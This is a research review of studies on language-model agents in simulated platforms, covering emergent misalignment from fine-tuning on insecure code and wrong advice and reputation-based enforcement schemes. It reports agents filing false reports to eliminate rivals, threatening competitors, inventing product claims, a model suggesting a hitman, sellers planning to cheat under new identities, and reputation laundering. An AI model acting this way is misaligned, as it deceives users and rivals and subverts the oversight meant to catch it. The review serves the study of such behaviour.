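This method relies on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without warning about them. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. One of its answers suggested a hitman to someone who was fed up with her husband. The original model never gave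 misaligned answers to these questions. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning, was about 50%.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, perhaps for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the examples as well as their content.

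Ye and Steinhardt took their training data from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In that paper, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used GPT-4o to write wrong answers to questions about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Training a model on wrong answers in any one of these subjects was enough to produce broad misalignment. They also found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", and strengthening or weakening it increased or reduced the misalignment. After training on insecure code, about 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

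### Violations, reports and removals

Although the fine-tuned bad agents were instructed to follow the rules, they broke them substantially more often than the good agents in all three environments. The prompted bad agents broke them even more often. Violations in the marketing simulation included invented product claims and fake user endorsements.

In the marketing and chatbot simulations, false reports made up a much larger share of the fine-tuned bad agents' reports than of the good agents'. Some bad agents explained their motive in their written reasoning. One reported an agent because its product looked like a direct competitor, and added that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Another reported an agent because its post about a JBL speaker might be drawing customers away. In the fishery simulation, however, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports.

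A few agents also misused private messages, though such messages were rare. In the marketing simulation, some threatened competitors or asked other agents to report a third agent. In the chatbot contest, one agent urged another to argue that more trade with the United States was a very bad idea, hoping the user would dislike the answer.

In the marketing and chatbot simulations, agents whose instructions told them to win but didn't mention the enforcement system filed only modestly more false reports than good agents. They filed nearly as many as the fine-tuned agents only after receiving the hint about getting rid of competitors. In the fishery simulation, even without the hint, they reported other agents so indiscriminately that most agents were removed within three rounds, before overfishing could become a problem.

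Ye and Steinhardt measure how accurately the platform removed violators by comparing the share of violators it removed (the true positive rate) with the share of compliant agents it removed (the false positive rate). They track both rates over a simulation and combine them into a single score. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better.

| Type of bad agent | Marketing | Chatbot | Fishery |
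|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Prompted to win at any cost | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| Same, with a hint about removing rivals | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Same, with explicit instructions to use reports | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

With fine-tuned bad agents, removing accused agents in the chatbot contest was little better than removing agents at random. When agents were explicitly told to abuse reports, all three scores fell below 1, meaning random removal would have worked better. The system worked best in the fishery with fine-tuned agents, where the reports were mostly accurate.

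These scores may be slightly too low. An agent counts as a violator if the verifier flagged it in any round, and an agent removed in round 2 has had little time to break a rule. Some bad agents removed early may therefore count as compliant.

### What a false report is worth

With 16 marketing agents and no abstentions, each agent gets an average of 4 of the 64 votes per round. Removing one raises the average to 64/15, or about 4.27. The agent that files the report gains only about 0.27 votes per round, and the other 14 survivors gain the same without reporting. But the agent loses nothing by reporting and the removal is permanent, so over 14 further rounds the removal adds about 3.7 votes for each survivor that stays in the simulation.

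An agent gains more votes by removing a popular rival than by removing an unpopular one. If an agent that usually gets 12 votes is removed and its voters spread evenly over the others, each of those gains 0.8 votes per round. Agents see the most popular posts, so the best targets are also the easiest to find. Removing a rival also has some defensive value, because any agent can remove any other with a single report.

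An agent gains as much from a false report as from an accurate one, so an agent that cares only about its score has no reason to check whether a rival broke a rule. It can do a lot of damage without seeking out innocent targets.

In the fishery, by contrast, the gain from removing an agent depends on how much it has been fishing. Removing an agent that takes 100 fish per round leaves 100 more fish in the lake, compared with 11 for an agent that takes 11. The most valuable targets are usually the agents that break the rule on sustainable fishing, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report accurately. Ye and Steinhardt use this to explain the difference between the environments, and take it as a sign that the fine-tuned agents' false reports are strategic.

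This explanation works less well for the chatbot contest. Ye and Steinhardt argue that its competitors are interchangeable, as in marketing, so a false report against any of them is an advantage. But under their scoring rules, the total points available fall as agents are removed. Sixteen agents play eight matches and average 0.5 points each. If the platform removes one, the remaining 15 can play only seven matches, with one agent sitting out, and the average drops to 7/15, or about 0.47.

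Even removing an agent that wins every match doesn't help the others on average. Before its removal, it took one of the eight points and the other 15 agents shared seven, and they still share seven afterwards. A false report might improve an agent's rank on the leaderboard, or the agent might assume that fewer competitors must be better, but false reporting is not a dependable way to earn more points.

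Since reports are free and unlimited, a perfectly calculating marketing agent would report nearly every rival at the first opportunity, before any of them could report it. The agents in the study reported much less than that.

### How far the checks go

Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, using the same training data. As with Qwen, the fine-tuned bad agents filed more false than accurate reports in the marketing and chatbot simulations, and mostly accurate ones in the fishery.

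How often bad agents filed false reports did not clearly depend on the number of agents or on the number of popular posts they could see. In marketing, however, the average gain from removing one rival falls from 0.27 votes with 16 agents to 0.016 with 64. Ye and Steinhardt suggest two possible reasons for the lack of an effect: false reports may be worth filing whenever the system allows them, or current models may not be sophisticated enough to adapt to the level of competition. The falling gain is compatible with the first reason, because even a small gain is worth having when filing a report has no downside. But agents that ignored the size of the gain would probably also file false reports at a steady rate.

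In the marketing simulation, doubling the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples increased the number of false reports from bad agents and the number of accurate reports from good agents. With only 1,000 examples, neither kind filed any reports. Ye and Steinhardt think this was too little training for the agents to use the reporting tool coherently. That explanation is strange, because the training data consist of advice and code and contain no lessons in filing reports. More training evidently made both kinds of agent more willing to report, but it is unclear why.

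The results also depend on the verifier's labels. Ye and Steinhardt checked the labels with GPT-5.4, a stronger model that read full transcripts and applied much more detailed criteria.

| Environment | Agents checked | Flagged by the verifier | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Agreement | Cleared by the verifier but flagged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 896 | 275 (31%) | 341 (38%) | 88.8% | 83 of 621 (13%) |
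| Chatbot | 887 | 498 (56%) | 548 (62%) | 80.8% | 110 of 389 (28%) |
| Fishery | 480 | 262 (55%) | 335 (70%) | 81.5% | 81 of 218 (37%) |

The 81–89% agreement between the verifier and GPT-5.4 is good enough to support the general pattern. The verifier tends to miss violations, so some of the reports that count as false were probably true. This matters least in marketing, where GPT-5.4 found violations by only 13% of the agents that the verifier had cleared. Both judges are OpenAI models, though, and might both miss things that a human reader would notice.

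### Strategy or bad judgement

The same table suggests that random reporting, without any strategy, could explain the results. The verifier flagged 31% of the marketing agents, so an agent that picked its targets at random would be wrong about 69% of the time, compared with 45% in the fishery. Random reporting alone would therefore produce mostly false reports in marketing and mostly accurate ones in the fishery. Violations are also easier to recognise in the fishery, because every agent can see the catches.

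This can't be the full explanation. In the chatbot contest, the verifier flagged more than half of the agents, yet the bad agents' reports were mostly false there too. The good agents had the same information as the bad ones but made fewer mistakes.

The bad agents may file false reports because they are worse at judging violations. They were trained to give wrong answers, and accusing an innocent rival is a wrong answer. The comparison with good agents doesn't rule this out, because the good agents practised giving correct answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual tests for emergent misalignment can mistake a loss of capability for misalignment. They compared eight models after training on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. To test whether poor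 judgement explains the false reports, researchers could ask Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents to identify violations when they have nothing to gain from the answer. If they did this as well as the good agents, poor judgement could not be the explanation.

Research on emergent misalignment doesn't clearly favour the strategic explanation either. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, which doesn't sound like a plan to remove competitors. They also caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They found that the model misbehaves most on prompts close to its training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from that data and misbehaviour.

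The chatbot contest may not be a clean test of how far misalignment spreads, because its agents answer requests from users, as the assistants in the training data do. Some of the violations could just be the bad advice that the agents learned to give. The false reports in the marketing simulation are harder to explain as a direct product of the training, because deciding to report a rival marketer is much further from answering questions about health or car repairs.

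The reminder about reporting also makes the chatbot contest harder to interpret. Ye and Steinhardt put it in the same sentence as a suggestion to think about moving up the leaderboard. Good and bad agents both received it, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own, but it might have led bad agents to connect reporting with winning.

Ye and Steinhardt also contrast the fine-tuned agents, which adapted their reports to the environment, with the prompted agents, which reported indiscriminately in the fishery. However, the two groups differ in their models as well as their instructions. The fine-tuned agents use the standard instruction-following version of Qwen, while the prompted agents use a version that reasons at length before answering.

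The best evidence that agents filed reports strategically is their own written reasoning. GPT-5.4 searched the reasoning of 896 marketing agents for signs that they used reports to gain an advantage, and found such signs much more often among bad agents than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt note that this probably underestimates the problem, since an agent can act on a motive without writing it down. Written statements can also mislead. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some narrowly trained models produce harmful output while describing themselves as aligned. Still, when an agent writes that it is reporting a rival to eliminate competition and then files the report, an innocent explanation is unlikely.

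Separate evidence suggests that language models look for weaknesses in systems meant to keep them honest. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), model-run sellers traded in a simulated market where only a reputation system protected buyers, and nobody told the sellers to exploit that system. All sellers planned to cheat towards the end of the simulation, and 63% planned to return under a new identity, but only 16% planned to exploit the delay before bad behaviour affected their reputation. These figures measure the sellers' intentions, which may differ from their actions, but their preference for low-risk opportunities is hard to explain as confusion.

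Some of the fine-tuned agents therefore probably filed false reports to get rid of competitors, and others were probably careless or mistaken. The size of each group matters because a penalty for false reports could deter an agent that weighs gains against losses, but it would not help an agent that can't tell a violation from an honest post.

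## Weighing reports by the reporter's record

A platform may not know whether a false report came from a schemer or a careless agent, but it can count how often each agent has been wrong. In the second half of their study, Ye and Steinhardt compare five enforcement mechanisms. One, called Naive, removes every accused agent. The other four have a small language model check accusations first, and differ in how they treat unreliable reporters.

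### What happens after a report

Under Checked, every report goes to Qwen3-0.6B, an open Alibaba model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the rules, the accused agent's visible actions from the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason. It returns 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation, and the platform removes the agent only for a 1. Ye and Steinhardt consider a larger model too expensive to use at scale. The reference verifier is a more capable model and also reads each agent's private reasoning.

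Checked filters out many baseless accusations, but the platform has to run a check on every report, however unreliable the reporter. There is also no penalty for a false report. If the verifier rejects it, the agent can accuse the same rival again in the next round, and the verifier may decide differently.

Backfire penalizes false reports by removing any agent whose report the verifier rejects. This soon removes agents that flood the system with accusations, but it also removes an honest agent that makes one mistake. If the verifier misses a real violation, Backfire removes the agent that reported it, and the violator stays.

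RepVote replaces this all-or-nothing penalty with a reputation score, a running estimate of how reliable an agent's reports have been. When an agent reports a rival, the platform adds the reporter's score to the rival's suspicion total. Once that total reaches a threshold, the verifier checks the rival. The platform then updates the score of every agent that contributed and resets the total to zero. The threshold equals a new agent's score, so one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. An agent with a poor record needs other agents to report the same rival too, or has to repeat the accusation itself.

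An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true and false reports so that its score never falls too far, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. EscRepVote, their answer to this, works like RepVote, except that a false report lowers the score by more than a valid one raises it, and each false report lowers it by more than the one before.

In both mechanisms, reputation only determines which accusations the verifier checks. Removal still requires the verifier to find a clear violation, so a false report can succeed only if the verifier is also wrong. This limits the value of a laundered reputation. The mechanisms protect innocent agents mainly by giving the verifier fewer chances to make a mistake.

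### Three penalties for a false report

Let *v* be the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed, and *f* the number it has rejected. The reputation score is

ρ = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + φ(*f*)).

The constants α and β set the starting score. With α = 2 and β = 1, a new agent starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. The function φ is the penalty for false reports, and Ye and Steinhardt analyse three versions of it:

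- symmetric, used in RepVote: φ(*f*) = *f*
- fixed but heavier: φ(*f*) = *kf*
- escalating, used in EscRepVote: φ(*f*) = *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*) = *kf*(*f* + 1)/2

They set *k* to 3. The table gives the score of an agent that has filed only false reports.

| False reports | Symmetric | Fixed heavier | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
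| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

To trigger a check alone with a single report, an agent needs a score of at least α/(α + β), which is where it started. Multiplying out the inequality

(α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + φ(*f*)) ≥ α / (α + β)

leaves β*v* ≥ αφ(*f*), or *v* ≥ 2φ(*f*) with the default values. One false report therefore takes two valid reports to offset under the symmetric rule and six under the other two. Five false reports take 10, 30 and 90.

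Suppose an agent files 100 reports, starting with the valid ones to build up credit, and includes as many false ones as it can without dropping below the threshold. The symmetric rule allows 33 false reports, the fixed heavier penalty allows 14, and the escalating penalty allows only 5, since a sixth would require 126 valid reports. With 1,000 reports, the limits are 333, 142 and 17. The first two limits grow in proportion to the number of reports, but the third grows only with the square root of that number.

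The same difference appears in the long run. Suppose a fraction *p* of an agent's *n* reports are false, so that *v* = (1 − *p*)*n* and *f* = *pn*. Under the symmetric rule, the score is

(α + (1 − *p*)*n*) / (α + β + *n*).

As *n* grows, α and β stop mattering and the score approaches 1 − *p*. With the fixed heavier penalty, the denominator becomes α + β + (1 − *p*)*n* + *kpn*, so the score approaches

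(1 − *p*) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*).

An agent that is wrong half the time settles at 0.5 under the first rule and at 0.25 under the second. With the escalating penalty, the denominator contains *kpn*(*pn* + 1)/2, which grows with the square of *n*, while the numerator grows only with *n*. The score therefore approaches zero for any *p* above zero.

Under the symmetric rule, an agent can stay above the threshold indefinitely if fewer than a third of its reports are false. Under the fixed heavier penalty, it can do so if fewer than a seventh are. Under the escalating penalty, any steady share of false reports eventually brings the agent down to the threshold.

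### Honest reporters lose their influence too

Ye and Steinhardt present this last result as a strength of EscRepVote, but the proof applies equally to honest agents that sometimes make mistakes. The table below uses the escalating penalty and assumes that errors occur at a steady rate.

| Share of reports rejected | After 20 reports | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
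| 10% | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

After 100 reports, an agent that is right nine times out of ten has about half the influence of a newcomer. After 1,000, 12 such agents would be needed to trigger one check. Reliable agents still have much higher scores than unreliable ones, but the threshold stays at 2/3, so checks become rarer as everyone's score falls. A platform could lower the threshold over time, but Ye and Steinhardt kept it fixed because adaptive thresholds create feedback loops that are harder to analyse.

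The simulations are too short to reveal the problem. Agents rarely report, so few would file even 20 reports in 15 rounds. On a real platform that runs for years, the most active honest reporters would be the first to lose their influence.

The share of rejected reports may also be well above an honest agent's true error rate. The small verifier has no access to the private reasoning, where an agent might write that it invented a claim. Only a score of 1 makes a report valid, so an "uncertain" verdict presumably counts against the reporter. Ye and Steinhardt give no error rate for this verifier.

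Escalation doesn't completely stop a persistent liar from triggering checks either, because its reports still add up. Suppose an agent accuses the same innocent rival in each of 15 rounds, nobody else reports that rival, and each failed check counts as one false report. Checked would run 15 checks, RepVote six and EscRepVote four. If the verifier had an independent 5% chance of wrongly confirming the accusation in each check, the rival's chance of removal would be 54%, 26% and 19%, respectively. In practice, successive checks cover some of the same posts, so the answers wouldn't be independent, but fewer checks would still help. If the suspicion total faded with time, repeating the accusation this way wouldn't work at all.

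### Results in 12 settings

Ye and Steinhardt tested the mechanisms in their marketing, chatbot and fishery simulations, with four types of bad agent in each. For each round, they plotted the true positive rate (the share of violators removed) against the false positive rate (the share of compliant agents removed), which gives a curve starting at zero. Random removal would follow the diagonal. Normalised AUC, the score given for Naive in the earlier table, is the area under the curve divided by the area under the diagonal over the same range of false positive rates.

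The figures in brackets are the verifier's token use compared with Checked, which measures the cost.

| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 (0.69) | 2.30 (0.86) | 2.76 (0.76) |
| Marketing | Win at any cost | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 (0.97) | 3.26 (1.04) | 3.25 (0.96) |
| Marketing | With a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 (0.98) | 2.22 (0.74) | 2.43 (0.70) |
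| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 (1.97) | 1.63 (1.38) | 1.94 (1.71) |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 (0.66) | 1.41 (0.64) | 2.39 (0.63) |
| Chatbot | Win at any cost | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 (0.96) | 3.35 (1.04) | 3.93 (0.96) |
| Chatbot | With a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 (0.94) | 3.16 (0.87) | 4.16 (0.93) |
| Chatbot | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 (0.83) | 1.62 (0.67) | 1.83 (0.75) |
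| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 (1.03) | 7.65 (1.02) | 4.47 (1.06) |
| Fishery | Win at any cost | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 (0.92) | 1.25 (1.25) | 1.91 (1.40) |
| Fishery | With a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 (1.25) | 1.52 (1.04) | 1.77 (1.30) |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 (0.14) | 1.56 (1.85) | 2.23 (0.69) |

EscRepVote comes first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and misses second place in the other by 0.01. Its lowest score is 1.77. Backfire wins five settings, more than any other mechanism, and all five involve agents given a hint or explicit instructions to abuse reports. It also has the lowest score in the table, 0.72 in the chatbot contest with fine-tuned agents.

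Backfire quickly removes agents that file many false reports. EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report, so a known liar can stay on the platform and keep breaking other rules until somebody successfully reports it. When bad agents abuse reports less, Backfire's penalty falls more often on honest mistakes. Against marketing agents told to win at any cost, Backfire removed about as many violators as EscRepVote by the end, but roughly twice as many compliant agents. Backfire fell below random in the chatbot contest, so it must have removed compliant agents at a higher rate than violators for much of that simulation.

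Ye and Steinhardt therefore favour EscRepVote for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. That is reasonable, but Backfire has the higher average over the 12 settings (3.03 against 2.76), and a platform that mainly faces deliberate abuse might prefer it.

The evidence that EscRepVote reduces verifier token use is less convincing. It used fewer tokens than Checked in eight settings but up to 71% more in the others, and its average use was 0.99 times Checked's. Agents that survive longer have more time to file reports, which may explain the settings where it used more.

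### How much the scores can show

Normalised AUC is awkward to compare across mechanisms because it covers a different range of false positive rates for each. If the curve is a straight line, the score is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A cautious mechanism that removes 20% of violators and 2% of compliant agents would score 10. One that removes 80% of violators and 20% of compliant agents would score only 4, although many platforms might prefer it. The highest possible score also depends on the range. A mechanism that immediately removed every violator would score at most 2 if it went on to remove every compliant agent, but could score 20 if it stopped at 10% of them. The shares of violators and compliant agents removed by the end of each simulation would be easier to interpret.

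The table has no error bars, but a second set of simulations gives a rough estimate of the noise. Ye and Steinhardt repeated nine of the settings with different values of *k*, using four random seeds instead of eight. The runs with *k* = 3 used the same mechanism as the main table, yet EscRepVote scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 against fine-tuned marketing agents, and 3.13 instead of 3.93 against chatbots instructed to win no matter what. Both changes are larger than EscRepVote's lead over RepVote in the same setting. EscRepVote's ten wins in 12 comparisons with RepVote are better evidence than any single gap.

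*k* = 3 gave the best score in six of the nine settings, and *k* = 1 never did. An appendix mistakenly describes *k* = 1 as a symmetric rule, but the main text correctly describes it as keeping the escalation. With *k* = 1 the total penalty is *f*(*f* + 1)/2, so the first false report adds 1, the second 2 and the third 3. The simulations therefore compare gentle and steep escalation, and even gentle escalation came second in five of the nine settings. The fixed heavier penalty appears only in the proofs, so the simulations can't show how much of EscRepVote's advantage comes from escalation and how much from heavier penalties in general.

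### Removing bad agents or changing their behaviour

These results show how well the mechanisms remove violators, but not whether the threat of removal makes agents behave better, because Ye and Steinhardt don't report violation rates for each mechanism. The labels don't show this either, because an agent that broke a rule in round 2 and then reformed gets the same label as an agent that kept breaking rules.

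The simulation also gives agents little reason to change how they report. Their instructions don't mention any penalty for the reporter, and nobody tells an agent its reputation score or whether its last accusation failed. Under Backfire, an agent could perhaps guess the rule from the list of banned agents, but under EscRepVote it has almost nothing to infer the rule from. In the fishery, Backfire reduced verifier use by 86% when agents were instructed to abuse reports. This was probably because the abusers had been banned, since they had no clear warning that might have made them stop.

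A better test would give agents the rules in advance and show them their scores. It would then compare the survivors' later behaviour with that of the same kinds of agent on a platform without enforcement. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, found that reputation can change how language models act when they know that others will hear about their actions. In the main game, one agent decides whether to accept a loss so that another gains more, and no pair meets twice. The recipient can then post a public comment about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

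When the game had no known end, none of the four reasoning models that Zhu and colleagues tested ever helped without these comments. With comments, DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode always helped, o4-mini helped 98% of the time, and the other two about 70%. When the game had a known last round, reasoning models mostly refused to help even with comments, as backward reasoning from that round predicts. Reinforcement learners also respond to reputation. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, found that cooperation depended on how far information about an agent's past behaviour could spread.

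The comments were mostly honest enough to be useful, but the game gives a recipient no obvious reason to lie about a donor it will never meet again. Marketing agents do have a reason, because a rival's removal brings them votes. Competition also affects language models in ways that payoffs may not predict. In *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), a simulation of peer review in which scores decide who gets access, agents sabotaged members of their own group, which a payoff-based model did not predict.

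### Rewarding honest reports without a verifier

All the mechanisms except Naive depend on a verifier to decide which reports were right. Peer prediction rewards honest reports without one. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) propose paying each rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report on the same product.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of raters and a bad one 45%. A rater who dislikes the product thinks it is more likely to be bad, but still sees a 54% chance that the next rater will like it. If the system simply rewarded agreement, this rater would do best to lie and claim to like it.

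Peer prediction removes that incentive. The system uses each report to estimate the chance that the next rater's report will be favourable, which is 54% after "dislike" and 71% after "like". It then pays the rater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the next rater's actual answer. For the rater who disliked the product, an honest report earns −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75. The system can add a constant so that payments aren't negative. Honesty is each rater's best choice as long as the others are honest, and raters needn't do any calculations.

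The same method could reward agents for judging whether posts are misleading, even when most reviewers are likely to miss the problem. But it would need at least two reviews of the same post. Voluntary reports would be too sparse for that, so the platform would have to assign reviewers.

The payments must also outweigh what competing agents gain by lying. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying the payments until honesty is worth more than that gain. In their example, a rater who likes a product but reports disliking it loses only about 0.065. In the 16-agent marketing simulation, an early removal is worth about 3.7 votes to each survivor. If one false report were enough to remove a rival, the platform would have to multiply the payments by about 57. The payment for an honest favourable review would then vary by more than 50 votes depending on the other reviewer's answer, while agents average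 4 votes per round.

Collusion is another weakness, since two raters who agree on their answers in advance can predict each other perfectly. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the comparison rater at random after the reports are in. Random selection helps less when the reviewers are copies of one model. The method assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the product's quality, but copies may all overlook the same misleading claim and earn rewards for agreeing that it is fine.

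*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A small model estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with a second model's answer to the same question. The second model's reward is the increase in the log of that probability. In one experiment, rewards from a model with only 0.135 billion parameters restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost in malicious fine-tuning.

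Qiu and colleagues also found that ordinary language model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. This is worrying for Ye and Steinhardt's small verifier, which checks agents with about 130 times as many parameters. But the tasks are different, and noticing a hateful post is probably easier than catching an expert in a lie. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the peer prediction score is a model's whole payoff, which isn't true of an agent with a product to sell.

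### Forgiveness

In EscRepVote, old mistakes never expire, so an agent can recover only by filing valid reports. It needs 6 in total after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. Recovery also becomes harder to start, because an agent at 0.17 needs four reports, or support from others, before the verifier checks its target. Without that check, it can't earn credit for being right.

One remedy is to count only an agent's most recent reports. With a window of 40 reports, an honest agent that is wrong 5% of the time would stay at about 0.80 instead of drifting towards zero, and an agent that is wrong half the time would stay at 0.03. However, some laundering would become sustainable again, because a dishonest agent could file three false reports in every 40 indefinitely without dropping below the threshold. That is only about half the share that the fixed heavier penalty allows.

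The penalties could also be milder. Ye and Steinhardt mention reduced visibility and temporary suspension as alternatives to permanent removal, which would make mistakes less harmful but also weaken the incentive to comply. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* similarly argues for proportional, reversible sanctions and for testing ways for agents to repair their standing. Under EU platform law, people who frequently file unfounded notices already face only a temporary suspension of the processing of their notices.

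Easier recovery helps attackers who behave well until their reputation matters. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in groups of language models that debate a question and then combine their answers. In one of its examples, three dishonest agents with excellent records outvote seven honest ones on a simple geometry problem, because the system gives more weight to agents that have done well in the past.

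MiniRep evaluates each new answer as well as the agent's record. It reduces the weight of agents that have recently behaved suspiciously, but they can recover. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it averaged 61.95% accuracy under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. EscRepVote similarly protects against sudden betrayal, because a good record can trigger a check but can't decide its outcome.

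### Coordinated reporters and new identities

A group of agents can combine their scores to trigger a check. Under EscRepVote, seven agents with three false reports each are enough if they all accuse the same rival. Zhu and colleagues tested a conspiracy of two agents that never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the conspirators because they compared the comments with their own experience. But a larger group could supply much more of the information that others rely on.

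Zhang and colleagues limit the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model. This limit requires a trustworthy record of which model each agent uses, and it could penalise unrelated companies that use the same popular model.

Instead of recruiting allies, an owner can create them with a Sybil attack, in which one operator controls many identities that appear to be independent. The owner of a marketing agent could use these identities to multiply its accusations. It could also set up disposable accounts that openly break the rules, then report them with its main account to build a record of valid reports. Under EscRepVote, reporting six such accounts would cancel the penalty for one false report. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations have a fixed population, so they can't test this.

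Coordinated feedback may already be common in agent registries. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries in which AI agents can rate each other, and its contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found suspected Sybil feedback for 81% of the properly registered Ethereum agents that offered a service, the highest share of any category. *AgentValve* (2026) summarises measurements by Xiong and colleagues on three blockchains, where 59% to 91% of reviewers appeared to belong to coordinated campaigns because they shared an original source of funds. A shared source of funds doesn't prove coordination. On two of the three chains, removing these reviewers would leave more than three quarters of the rated agents with no feedback.

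Most of this manipulation seems to inflate ratings, while a marketing agent would want to damage its rivals. Both kinds depend on identities that are easy to create, as does whitewashing, in which an agent with a bad record starts again under a new name. EscRepVote makes whitewashing attractive, because a new account starts at 2/3 and an agent with one false report has only 1/3. Relaunching is better for the agent whenever it is easier than filing six valid reports. The obvious countermeasure is to give newcomers less influence until they have earned it, but *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that this also disadvantages honest newcomers. If all accounts started at 1/3, a new platform would need two reports for its first check, so a lone witness would have to repeat the accusation in a later round.

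Other proposals make identities harder to fake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified person or organisation, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead rates a service provider by following past payments outward from sellers the buyer already trusts, so fake accounts need real money from that network to gain influence. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending. The method would need to change to weigh accusations, perhaps by giving more weight to agents that have paid to use the platform for longer.

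Alechina, Halpern and colleagues assume that agents can leave and return under another name, which may make fines impossible to collect. They pay agents to watch for violations and fund the payments from fees for using the system's services. An agent can't avoid these fees by changing its name, because it pays them whenever it uses a service.

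## Reinforcement learners that acquire norms from public sanctions

Sanctions influence Ye and Steinhardt's agents only through what the agents read about recent rounds. In an older line of research, sanctions are part of training, and agents learn over millions of steps what their group punishes. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used small neural networks trained from scratch, so they are dated compared with today's language model agents. They are still useful because they separate obeying a norm from punishing those who break it, and an enforcement system needs both skills.

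### Why punishing is harder to learn than complying

In reinforcement learning, a penalty counts as a negative reward, so training makes the punished action less likely. If the expected fine is larger than the gain from misleading, a seller that tries both honest and misleading posts often enough will learn to post honestly, even if nobody tells it the rule.

A reinforcement learner has to be fined before it can learn from the fine. If the platform catches one misleading post in four, there is a 32% chance that a seller's first four all escape, and each success makes the seller more likely to mislead again. Becker's formula, in which a rare large fine deters as well as a frequent small one, assumes that offenders already know the odds. When fines are rare, a learner may form a habit of misleading before it is ever fined.

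Reporting has the opposite pattern of rewards. In the ten-seller example, a seller can lose more by filing a report than it gains, and the loss comes first. The later gain is hard to trace to the report, and the seller also benefits when a different seller files one. Training therefore teaches sellers to stop reporting, which is a learned version of the second-order free-rider problem. Researchers usually have to add a reward for punishing to get any useful punishment.

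### A public record of who punished whom

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that earn an extra reward for punishing whatever their group punishes, a design they call the Classifier Norm Model.

The method starts with a public record of every occasion when one agent is close enough to punish another. The record lists who the two agents were, what the first one saw and whether it punished. A decision not to punish counts as approval. Every agent can read the whole record, but not the others' rewards or parameters. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to a shared database of drivers honking at each other, which people and self-driving cars could both add to.

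Each agent trains its own classifier on the record. This is a second neural network, which looks at the image from just before a possible punishment and estimates how likely the group is to punish. During training, the agent then receives:

- +α for punishing when the classifier's estimate is 50% or more
- −β for punishing when the estimate is below 50%
- nothing extra when it doesn't punish

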